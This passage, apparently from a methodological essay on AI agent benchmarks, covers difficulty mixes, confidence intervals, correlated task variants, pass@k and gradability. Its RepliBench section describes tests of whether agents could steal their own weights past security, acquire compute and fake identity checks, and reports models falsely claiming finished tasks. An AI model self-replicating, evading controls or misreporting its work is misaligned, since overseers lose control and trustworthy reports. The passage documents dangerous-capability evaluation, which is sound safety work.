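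Designers and evaluators also drop tasks they can't run reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks and notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points. The actual effect is probably far smaller, because agents had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

### WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web

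WebVoyager is a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on it, including 87% for OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, and 89% for Browser Use, an open-source agent.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested how much skill these scores required. They built an agent that could only search Google, open one result and look for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. A language model had generated many of the tasks from examples, and many required little interaction with the website. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, estimated that about 15% of the tasks, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record, hardly needed a web agent.

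Xue and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They started from Mind2Web, an older dataset of tasks written by crowd workers, and found that 47% of the 650 tasks they checked were invalid or had outdated solutions. They kept or rewrote tasks that still worked, added some from a related dataset, and wrote 75 new ones. They set difficulty by the number of steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks take up to five steps, the 143 medium tasks take six to ten, and the 74 hard tasks take at least 11. Each task starts on a specified website. The researchers told the agents not to use Google Search, and people judged every run.

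Operator scored 61.3% and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3%. Browser Use scored 30.0%, slightly below SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The search agent solved 22% of a sample split about equally among easy, medium and hard tasks. It solved nearly 50% of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium tasks and 3% of the hard tasks.

The results by difficulty level give a rough limit on how much of these drops the difficulty mix can explain. The search agent did about as well on Online-Mind2Web's easy tasks as on WebVoyager, and Operator scored 83.1% on those tasks, close to its 87% on WebVoyager. For these two agents, WebVoyager seems about as hard as a test set made up almost entirely of easy tasks.

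A larger share of easy tasks doesn't fully explain Browser Use's 89% score on WebVoyager. A leaderboard kept by Steel.dev lists its success rate on Online-Mind2Web's easy tasks as 55.4%, so it would be expected to score only about 55% on a test set made up entirely of such tasks. The other 34 points need a different explanation, unless WebVoyager's tasks are easier than Online-Mind2Web's easy ones. Grading is one possible explanation. The reported score came from WebVoyager's automatic judge, which often accepted answers that the agent had made up. With GPT-4o as its model, the judge agreed with people on only 71% of Browser Use's runs.

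Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on a repaired version of WebVoyager. They replaced trivial tasks, updated old dates and named the website the agent had to use, and they had people judge the runs. Operator scored 68.6%, compared with 87% on the original WebVoyager. If the trivial tasks made up 15% of the set and Operator solved all of them, putting them back would raise its score only to about 73%. Most of the difference must therefore come from the other changes, so the match between Operator's original WebVoyager score and its score on easy tasks may be partly a coincidence. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which has its own web agent.

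The best agents have since saturated Online-Mind2Web. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reports a score of 97.3%, which the benchmark's creators and the evaluation company Careerflow had verified by July 2026. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* splits this score into 100% on easy tasks, 96.5% on medium tasks and 96.1% on hard tasks. It also lists another agent, Hark's Handoff, at 97.67%. Some smaller models still score much lower on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web and 78.2% on WebVoyager for its larger model.

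*Odysseys*, a newer benchmark of 200 long tasks that often span several websites, has the opposite mix. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates for GPT-5.4 in a conventional scaffold, where it works from screenshots, of 80% on easy tasks, 58.7% on medium tasks, 3.7% on hard tasks and 33.5% overall. These figures imply that about 109 of the 200 tasks are hard. If 60% of the tasks were easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, the same success rates would give a score of 66%.

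GPT-5.4 could score well above 3.7% with a different scaffold. When Lu, Lee and colleagues let it control the browser by writing code, it solved 69.7% of the hard tasks and 77.5% of the whole set. A test set with few hard tasks would have shown much less of this improvement.

### Correcting for the mix

The simplest remedy is to publish the pass rate and the number of tasks at each difficulty level, so that readers can apply their own weights. The number of tasks matters because pass rates based on few tasks are unreliable. In Lu, Xu and colleagues' *Webwright*, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on Online-Mind2Web overall, by 86.7% to 84.7%, but lost on the hard tasks, by 76.6% to 80.5%. The gap on the hard tasks is only about three tasks, which is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 is better at them.

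If evaluators know the mix of difficulty levels in the target domain, they can reweight the results by replacing w_d with v_d, each level's share of the domain. Suppose 20% of a company's coding tasks take under 15 minutes, 30% take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 50% take longer. If the tasks otherwise resemble those in SWE-bench Verified, the company should expect a success rate of about 67% from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 78% from Claude Sonnet 5.

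The drawback is lower precision. If the tasks at each level are independent draws, the standard error of the reweighted score is

√(Σ v_d² · p_d(1 − p_d) / n_d)

where n_d is the number of tasks at level d. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the standard error rises from 1.7 points with the original weights to 3.8 points with the company's, because half the score now depends on 45 tasks.

If nobody knows the target mix, evaluators can give every difficulty level equal weight. This prevents the most common kind of task from dominating the score, but the result still depends on where the designers draw the boundaries between levels. Treating SWE-bench Verified's three tasks over four hours as a separate level would give them a quarter of the total weight, making each worth more than eight percentage points.

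Researchers who test agents on only part of a benchmark can control the mix by drawing a fixed number of tasks from each difficulty level. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) instead used a random sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In that sample, 30% of tasks were rated as taking under 15 minutes, compared with 38.8% in the full set. This difference would lower the expected score of the baseline agent, which solved 27.8% of the full set, to about 25%.

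These corrections help only if the levels reflect how hard the tasks are for agents. Lu, Lee and colleagues drew almost equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks from BenchCAD, where a model writes a program to reconstruct a three-dimensional object from drawings. Without tools, GPT-5.5's average scores on the three levels were 43.4%, 44.6% and 43.3%, so any mix of them would have given nearly the same overall score.

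### When an easy-heavy mix is appropriate

A test set with mostly easy tasks isn't necessarily biased. If most tasks in the target domain are easy, such a set gives the right average score. A set with equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level would then make agents look less useful than they are. The original SWE-bench offers some support for this, since its tasks came from real projects and more than three-quarters took under an hour. However, it included only changes that came with a reported issue and new tests. Brand and Denain point out that engineers also design systems, build new features and work from vague requests.

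Xue and colleagues argue that Online-Mind2Web reflects real use better than WebVoyager because people wrote its tasks and it covers many popular websites. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how often people need tasks of each length done. Measuring that would require a random sample of the work people do in the domain, rated on the same difficulty scale as the benchmark. Logs of requests to agents would be easier to collect, but they probably contain too few hard tasks, because people stop asking for things that agents fail at.

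Even with such a sample, evaluators would have to decide whether to count tasks or working time. Suppose tasks at the four difficulty levels of SWE-bench Verified take 10 minutes, 35 minutes, two and a half hours and five hours. The 45 longest tasks are 9% of the set but would account for about 39% of the working time. An agent that solved every task under an hour and none of the longer ones would complete 91% of the tasks but only about 61% of the work by time.

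When an evaluation is meant to find the limit of what a model can do, the pass rate on the hardest tasks matters, however rarely people need them done. OpenAI, for example, developed SWE-bench Verified partly to track whether its models could do software engineering autonomously, as part of its framework for assessing catastrophic risks.

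## Few tasks per category and many variants of one task

A single category, such as the hardest tasks, provides few results from which to estimate an agent's success rate. If an agent solves two of the three SWE-bench Verified tasks rated as taking over four hours, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 94%. Other test sets have plenty of tasks, but many are variants of one template, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks would.

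### How little five tasks show

Suppose an agent solves four of the five database tasks in a test set, for a pass rate of 80%. An agent that can solve only half of all such tasks would do at least that well 19% of the time. If a test set has ten categories of five tasks each, and the agent's true success rate is 50% in all of them, there is an 87% chance that it scores 80% or more in at least one category. If a report highlights the agent's best category, that score could easily be due to luck.

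A confidence interval shows how much luck could matter. A method for calculating 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true success rate in 95% of repeated samples. The most common method goes 1.96 standard errors either side of the pass rate p over n tasks:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1−p)/n)

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Five results are too few for this approximation to be reliable. For four successes in five, the formula gives an interval from 45% to 115%. For five in five, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which would mean that the agent never fails. With five tasks, every possible result gives an interval that either has no width or extends below 0% or above 100%.

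The formula fails because it estimates the amount of chance variation from p, which may itself be far from the true rate. The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate θ for which the observed p is no more than z standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of p. Solving for θ gives

( p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Four successes in five now give an interval from 38% to 96%, and five in five give one from 57% to 100%. The table shows both intervals for an agent with a pass rate of 80%.

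| Tasks solved | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% |
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods of computing intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by rescoring many random resamples of the results, also contained it too rarely.

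The researchers recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method treats all success rates as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. For four successes in five, it gives an interval from 36% to 96%. The simulation favoured this method somewhat, because it drew the true rates from the same distribution that the method assumes. When the researchers drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

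### Why ten variants are not ten tasks

All of these intervals assume that the tasks are independent, but variants of one task rarely are. Suppose an agent has to change a flight in each of ten tasks, each time for a different passenger. An agent that has misunderstood the airline's rules will probably fail all ten, and one that knows how to make the change will probably solve all ten, so the tenth result adds very little to the first nine.

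The correlation ρ between outcomes on variants in the same family is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if the agent always solves either all of the variants or none. For example, ρ is about 0.5 if an agent solves 85% of the variants in half the families and 15% in the other half.

If each result has variance v, the total for a family of m independent variants has variance m·v. Correlation adds ρ·v for each of the m(m−1) ordered pairs of variants. The variance is therefore larger by a factor known as the design effect:

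1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tasks that would give an equally precise score. For example, 100 tasks in 10 families of 10, with ρ = 0.5, have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the score is only as precise as one from about 18 independent tasks. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 11.7 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 independent tasks.

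Writing more variants would barely help, because a family is never worth more than 1/ρ independent tasks, however many variants it has. Ten families with ρ = 0.5 are therefore worth at most 20 independent tasks. New families would help much more. If the same 100 tasks were split into 50 families of two, they would be worth about 67 independent tasks.

Even a weak correlation between variants of the same task matters when there are many variants. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), each template has 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1. This gives a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

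### Calculating the error from the results

Evaluators don't have to guess ρ if they have the result for each task and know which family it belongs to. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Leaving out a small correction, the formula is

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

Here s_ic is 1 if the agent solved variant i of family c and 0 if it failed, and s̄ is the overall pass rate.

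Suppose a test set has four families of five variants, and an agent solves 5, 5, 1 and 1 variants in the respective families. It has solved 12 of 20 tasks, or 60%, an average of three per family. Each family's count differs from that average by two, so the squared differences add up to 16. Dividing the square root of that sum, 4, by the 20 tasks gives a standard error of 20 percentage points. The ordinary formula for independent tasks gives 11 points.

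Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 families of school mathematics questions, each with the same question in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.62 points and the ordinary one 0.86. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

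Clustered standard errors rely on the normal approximation, so they are reliable only with a reasonable number of families. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them were too narrow on small test sets. Only a Bayesian model that gave each family its own success rate was accurate at every size tested. The 20-point standard error from four families therefore shows that the score is very uncertain, but it is only a rough estimate of how uncertain.

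*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how a large number of questions can make a benchmark's results look more precise than they are. The benchmark tests whether language models can recommend the right maintenance for industrial equipment. It consists of multiple-choice questions, not agent tasks, but its structure is common. The researchers generated 5,180 of the questions from only 118 rules written by engineers, or about 44 per rule. When they treated each rule, rather than each question, as one unit, the confidence intervals were 3.2 times wider, and the three leading models, which were within about two points of each other, could no longer be told apart.

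The researchers estimate the correlation within rules at 0.896 and conclude that the questions are equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. That count is probably too low. A correlation that high would make the intervals about six times wider, rather than 3.2 times, and nearly every model would get either almost all or almost none of the questions about a given rule right. But only 7.3% of rule-model combinations had a score of exactly 0% or 100%. Intervals 3.2 times wider correspond to about 500 independent questions, which is still less than a tenth of the total.

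### How much each family should count

Correlated variants make a score less precise, and families of unequal size can also shift it. Suppose a test set has one family of 16 variants and four tasks with no variants. An agent solves all 16 variants but only one of the other four tasks. There are three common ways to calculate its score:

| Weighting | Weight of each task in a family of size k | Weight of the large family | Score |
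|---|---|---|---|
| By task | 1 | 16 of 20 | 85% |
| By square root of family size | 1/√k | 4 of 8 | 62.5% |
| By family | 1/k | 1 of 5 | 40% |

As Nguyen and Fithian explain, weighting by task estimates the agent's success rate on a task drawn at random from the pool the test set represents. Weighting by family estimates its success rate on a task from a randomly drawn family. The square-root weighting, which METR uses for its 79 task families, is a compromise between them. It limits the influence of large families while still treating a family of 16 as more informative than a single task, but it doesn't estimate the success rate for any obvious population of tasks.

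Weighting by task makes sense if large families represent work that is common in the target domain. But often a family is large only because its template made variants easy to produce. Weighting by family then gives a better estimate, if the families are a fair sample of the domain. As with difficulty levels, the result also depends on where the designers draw the boundaries between families.

The choice of weighting can change the order of closely matched models. On the DiagnosticIQ questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 76.6% to 75.3% when every question counted equally. When De Silva and colleagues gave equal weight to each type of equipment, and to each rule within a type, GPT-5.4 led 73.5% to 72.0%. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, so neither order is reliable.

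### More runs are not more tasks

Running the same tasks again is much easier than writing new ones, and it increases the number of results. But it removes only part of the error. Miller separates the variance of a score over n tasks, with K runs of each, into two parts:

(V_between + V_within / K) / n

V_between is the variance in the agent's chance of success from one task to another. V_within is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the contribution of V_within, while more tasks reduce the contributions of both.

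Suppose the agent's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. V_between is then 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. Running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half, but additional runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds.

In practice, agents' results on a given task are often more consistent than in this example, so extra runs help less. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on the other 35. Differences between runs of the same task accounted for about a third of the total variance, so even unlimited runs would not remove the other two-thirds. The agent succeeded in 200 of the 1,024 runs. As an estimate of performance on similar tasks, this score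 has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 if the runs were independent.

METR's data show the same pattern across 26 models. Nguyen and Fithian calculated how often all of a model's runs on a task should have the same outcome if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and on how long the task takes people. They expected this for about 60% of the sets of runs but found it in 83%. The runs don't influence each other, but tasks of the same length differ in whether a particular model can do them, so further runs of a task mostly repeat what the first one showed. The statistical model they propose therefore gives less weight to each run when there are many runs of one task.

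Whether the error from having few tasks matters depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Enough runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but generalised accuracy remains uncertain unless more questions are added.

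The difference can be large on a small test set. In *PhysDesignBench*, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing optical circuits, and graded each design from 0 to 1. They ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on every task, and its average score was 0.316. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval was 0.305 to 0.326. When they also allowed for chance in which tasks were in the set, the interval was 0.230 to 0.400, about eight times as wide. The first interval alone could therefore make the agent's skill at this kind of engineering seem more precisely measured than it was.

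Repeated runs are still useful. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. A developer who changes a scaffold, runs the benchmark once and sees a gain of two points can't tell whether the change helped. More runs can show whether it helped on the benchmark's 500 tasks.

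A good report gives both the error from variation between runs and the error from the choice of tasks. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific problems with five runs each, estimates the variance between runs and separately resamples the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6.2 Sol, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 10.5 points when the tasks are resampled. Comparing the models task by task narrows this interval because it cancels out the effect of tasks that are easy or hard for both.

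### Counting a family as passed

Evaluators who group variants or runs also need a rule for when the group counts as a success. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each of five variants. If the family counts as passed when the agent solves any of them, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of passing is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67%

The agent fails four times out of five, yet it would pass two-thirds of such families. Correlation reduces this inflation by concentrating the successes in fewer families. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes, the agent would pass 39% of families at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 1.

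The opposite rule, which requires success on every variant, makes agents look weaker. An agent that solves each variant 80% of the time would pass only 33% of families with five independent variants.

The same choice arises with repeated runs of one task. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems such as scheduling, reports both for three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

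| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 56% | 22% |
| Medium | 41 | 44% | 15% |
| Hard | 34 | 32% | 3% |

The agent solved nearly a third of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one of them every time. Counting any success as a pass also makes the gap between hard and easy tasks look smaller. The pass rate on hard tasks is then more than half the rate on easy tasks, compared with about an eighth when the agent must succeed every time.

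Either rule can be appropriate, depending on how the agent is used. If a programmer can check each attempt easily, for example by running tests, then one good attempt out of three may be enough, and pass@3 measures how useful the agent is. An agent that issues refunds without supervision gets one attempt per customer, so pass@3 would greatly overstate how often it gets the refund right. Either figure is easier to interpret if the evaluator also reports the pass rate for a single run.

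### RepliBench

*RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, combines task families, variants of different difficulty and repeated attempts. It tests whether agents have the abilities they would need to copy themselves across the internet without human help. It covers four such abilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), getting copies to run on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to those computers. Each ability is split into smaller parts, for a total of 20 task families. In one family, the agent must move a model's weights to another server past security measures of various strengths. In another, it must open an account with a cloud provider and pass simulated email and text message checks.

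AISI's announcement gives the number of tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a figure caption, so the average family has three or four tasks. That is too few to estimate a single family's success rate with any precision.

AISI tested seven models. The best had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families (75%), but on only nine (45%) when tested on the hardest variants. Which figure matters more depends on the defences an agent would meet. If the hardest variants resemble the security of a well-protected AI company, the lower figure is the better guide to whether the agent could steal its own weights there. An agent looking for somewhere to run could choose the least protected computers it can find, so the easier variants may be more relevant to that step.

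The threshold is also low. If attempts are independent, an agent needs only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Ten attempts may be realistic for opening a cloud account, where a failed application has few consequences. They are less realistic for stealing weights, since a failed attempt could alert the company.

A count of families passed is also not a good measure of how close an agent is to replicating itself. The 20 families, which AISI did not draw at random from a larger domain, are more like a checklist of abilities that an agent would need together, so one missing ability could stop it. Every model failed the identity check, for example, where the agent had to produce a convincing selfie and a matching fake identity document. AISI argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate itself, but doesn't claim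 that a model that can do them all could combine them.

Some of the failures may have had little to do with ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip steps that seemed unethical. Such failures make a model look less capable than it is. More attempts help if these failures are intermittent, which is one reason to use pass@10 when testing whether a model has a dangerous ability.

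## Tasks chosen because they are easy to grade

An automatic benchmark can only include tasks whose results a program can check. The instructions must define success precisely, and the agent must be able to finish without asking anyone for missing information. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the tasks in most AI benchmarks as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. Much paid work isn't like this. For example, a manager who asks for a better plan often can't say beforehand what it would contain.

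Let g be the share of the target domain that a program can grade, p_g the agent's success rate on that share, and p_u its success rate on the rest. A benchmark made up only of gradable tasks estimates p_g, while the agent's success rate across the domain is

g · p_g + (1 − g) · p_u

The benchmark therefore overstates the agent's performance by

(1 − g) · (p_g − p_u)

A benchmark limited to tasks that a program can grade can misstate an agent's overall success rate, even if every task in it is sound. If a program can grade 40% of the work, and an agent succeeds on 80% of that work and 50% of the rest, the agent scores 80% on the benchmark but its true success rate is 62%. Reweighting can't correct the score without results from the rest of the work. If agents did better on the work a program can't grade, the benchmark would understate their success rate instead.

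Selecting for easy grading can exclude whole tasks, such as choosing a research question, or only some of a task's requirements. For example, a coding task may be graded only on whether the new code works, because a program can easily test that but not whether the documentation is clear.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

In August 2025, METR measured how much these ungraded requirements matter. It took 18 issues from open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js (a JavaScript library) and three from Hypothesis (a Python testing tool). The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a basic scaffold, without seeing the tests the developers had written for their own solutions.

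One task was to write a function that extracts part of a string without cutting an emoji in half. The developers' 26 tests cover cases such as empty strings and negative positions. They don't check whether the agent documented the function or wrote its own tests, though the project expects both.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs (95% interval: 19% to 57%). METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, from different tasks, to see whether the project could accept them without substantial extra work. None was usable as it stood, including the four that had passed every test.

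| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Many of these problems are easy to fix individually, but every submission had at least three of them. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task. The estimate is rough because the reviewers weren't the projects' developers.

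An agent that meets each of five requirements 90% of the time would meet all five only 59% of the time if its failures were independent.

Four submissions are too few to show how often code that passes the tests is usable. With 0 of 4 usable, the Wilson interval is 0% to 49%. With 0 of 15, it is 0% to 20%, which barely overlaps the interval for passing the tests. The projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than most software. But METR chose issues with thorough tests, and such issues may be more clearly specified than most, which could have made the agent look better.

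### What maintainers accept

In a larger study from March 2026, METR had project maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, review patches (proposed code changes) for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check this, the maintainers reviewed some of the failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and METR found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work.

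The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted in the past, without being told which patches were human-written. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 100% means the model's patches were accepted as often as the human ones.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rate (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all patches, or about a third after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

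The gap was about as large when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so fussiness about small details doesn't seem to explain it. Maintainers often rejected patches for poor code quality, but they also found some that passed the tests yet broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx (a documentation tool) and 43 for pytest (a testing tool). Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so these differences may reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

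The way evaluators grade patches may also affect how models rank. METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. GPT-5 had a slightly longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4 based on the tests (39 minutes compared with 35), but a shorter one based on the maintainers' decisions (two minutes compared with four). These estimates are unstable because SWE-bench Verified has too narrow a range of task lengths to fit a time horizon well.

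### Ability or test conditions

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review. The human patches in the comparison were the versions that the projects finally accepted.

Evaluators can find out how much of the gap comes from these conditions by changing one at a time while keeping the tasks and reviewers the same. They could first tell the agent the project's standards and show it examples of accepted patches. If the acceptance rate then rises close to the pass rate, the agent had the ability but lacked the information. METR thinks better prompts and scaffolds would probably solve many of the problems, but it didn't test this. Its August instructions covered testing, but the reviewers still found inadequate tests in 14 of the 15 submissions.

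A second experiment would return the maintainers' comments to the agent and let it revise the patch. Evaluators should record how much time the maintainers spend, since a patch that needs one short comment is far more useful than one that needs a detailed explanation of the solution. Evaluators could also give skilled developers who are new to the project a single attempt without feedback. If maintainers also accepted only a third of the developers' patches, the test conditions would explain most of the gap.

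There is some reason to expect a gap in ability as well. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding outputs that meet some standard. This is easiest when a program can check the outputs, as in coding and mathematics, so models may improve fastest on the kinds of task that benchmarks can grade. But developers may be able to use language models as judges to reward qualities that are harder to check. The March study already shows some progress on these qualities, since the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

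It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Pass rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Comparisons between different tasks are harder to interpret. METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode, another coding benchmark, than on its own suite because MirrorCode's tasks have precise, checkable specifications, because AI companies train on similar tasks, or both. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several explanations of this kind on METR's task data and found little or no support for any of them, which it attributed mostly to limitations of the data and the method. Most of METR's tasks have definite right answers, so they are poorly suited to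 detecting an effect of gradability.

### Tasks that depend on judgement

The two code studies compared graders on tasks that already had automatic tests, so they can't show how agents do on work that no program can grade. Kinniment and colleagues included some work of this kind in METR's November 2026 update, alongside the longer tasks for measuring time horizons. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

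Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. None of the designs was useful to METR, so the bar is presumably set below usefulness. That result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many human researchers' proposals the same judges would find useful. The task with philosophical arguments is more informative in this respect because it has a human comparison.

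*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar kind of judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The benchmark has 92 pairs and uses experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with these answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the standard error of the model's score is at least five points, so the model was probably worse than the researchers and may have been little better than chance.

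Models do well on some tasks that are hard to grade. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Adjusting test scores by a single amount to account for hard-to-grade work would therefore be wrong for at least one of these two tasks.

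According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite. But the suite's tasks were both easier and more verifiable, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

### Grading by experts and rubrics

Evaluators can include tasks that are harder to check by having experts grade the results. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it used a task called Sunlight, in which the agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. Such tasks were a small part of the evidence, which also included the model's scores on 212 benchmarks.

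Expert grading is expensive partly because evaluators can't reuse it. A test suite can grade any number of new agents at almost no cost, but experts have to review each new agent's work. Their standards may also change. METR notes that open-source projects may come to expect different things as agents write and review more of their code, which would make acceptance rates from different years hard to compare.

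Experts are also inconsistent, as the 68% acceptance rate for human patches shows. That rate is based on 47 patches, so its Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%, and METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 54% instead of 68% would reduce the average gap between tests and maintainers from 24 points to about 16, while dividing by 80% would increase it to about 29.

Dividing by the human acceptance rate also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they accept good patches at rate s and bad ones at rate f, and their overall acceptance rate is a, the true share of good patches is

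(a − f) / (s − f)

In the March study, maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests. If maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones, about 58% of the patches that passed were good. If they also accept one bad patch in ten, the figure falls to about 51%.

Using several reviewers helps less than one might expect. If each of three reviewers has a 68% chance of accepting a good patch, and their errors are independent, a majority will accept it 76% of the time. A majority vote won't remove a mistaken objection that the reviewers share.

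A rubric, or list of specific criteria, can make grading more consistent by replacing one broad judgement with several narrower ones. For example, METR used five categories of problem in the August study, which also make it clear why a submission failed. But a submission can meet every criterion and still have a fault that isn't on the list, so METR treated its rubric scores as an upper bound on the agent's performance.

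Baig and colleagues used other methods to make expert judgements more reliable. Researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence. These steps increased agreement, but filtering out the less certain cases again selects tasks that are easy to grade. Scores on the benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how models handle proposals on which experts are divided.

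For tasks with automatic tests, evaluators can spend less on expert review by running the tests on every task and having experts review only a random sample of the passes. If an agent passes 80% of tasks and experts accept 60 of 100 sampled passes, its estimated rate of usable work is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Sampling the passes adds a standard error of about four percentage points. This method works only if the tests rarely reject good work, which evaluators can check by having experts review some failures too.

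## Time horizons as a measure across difficulties

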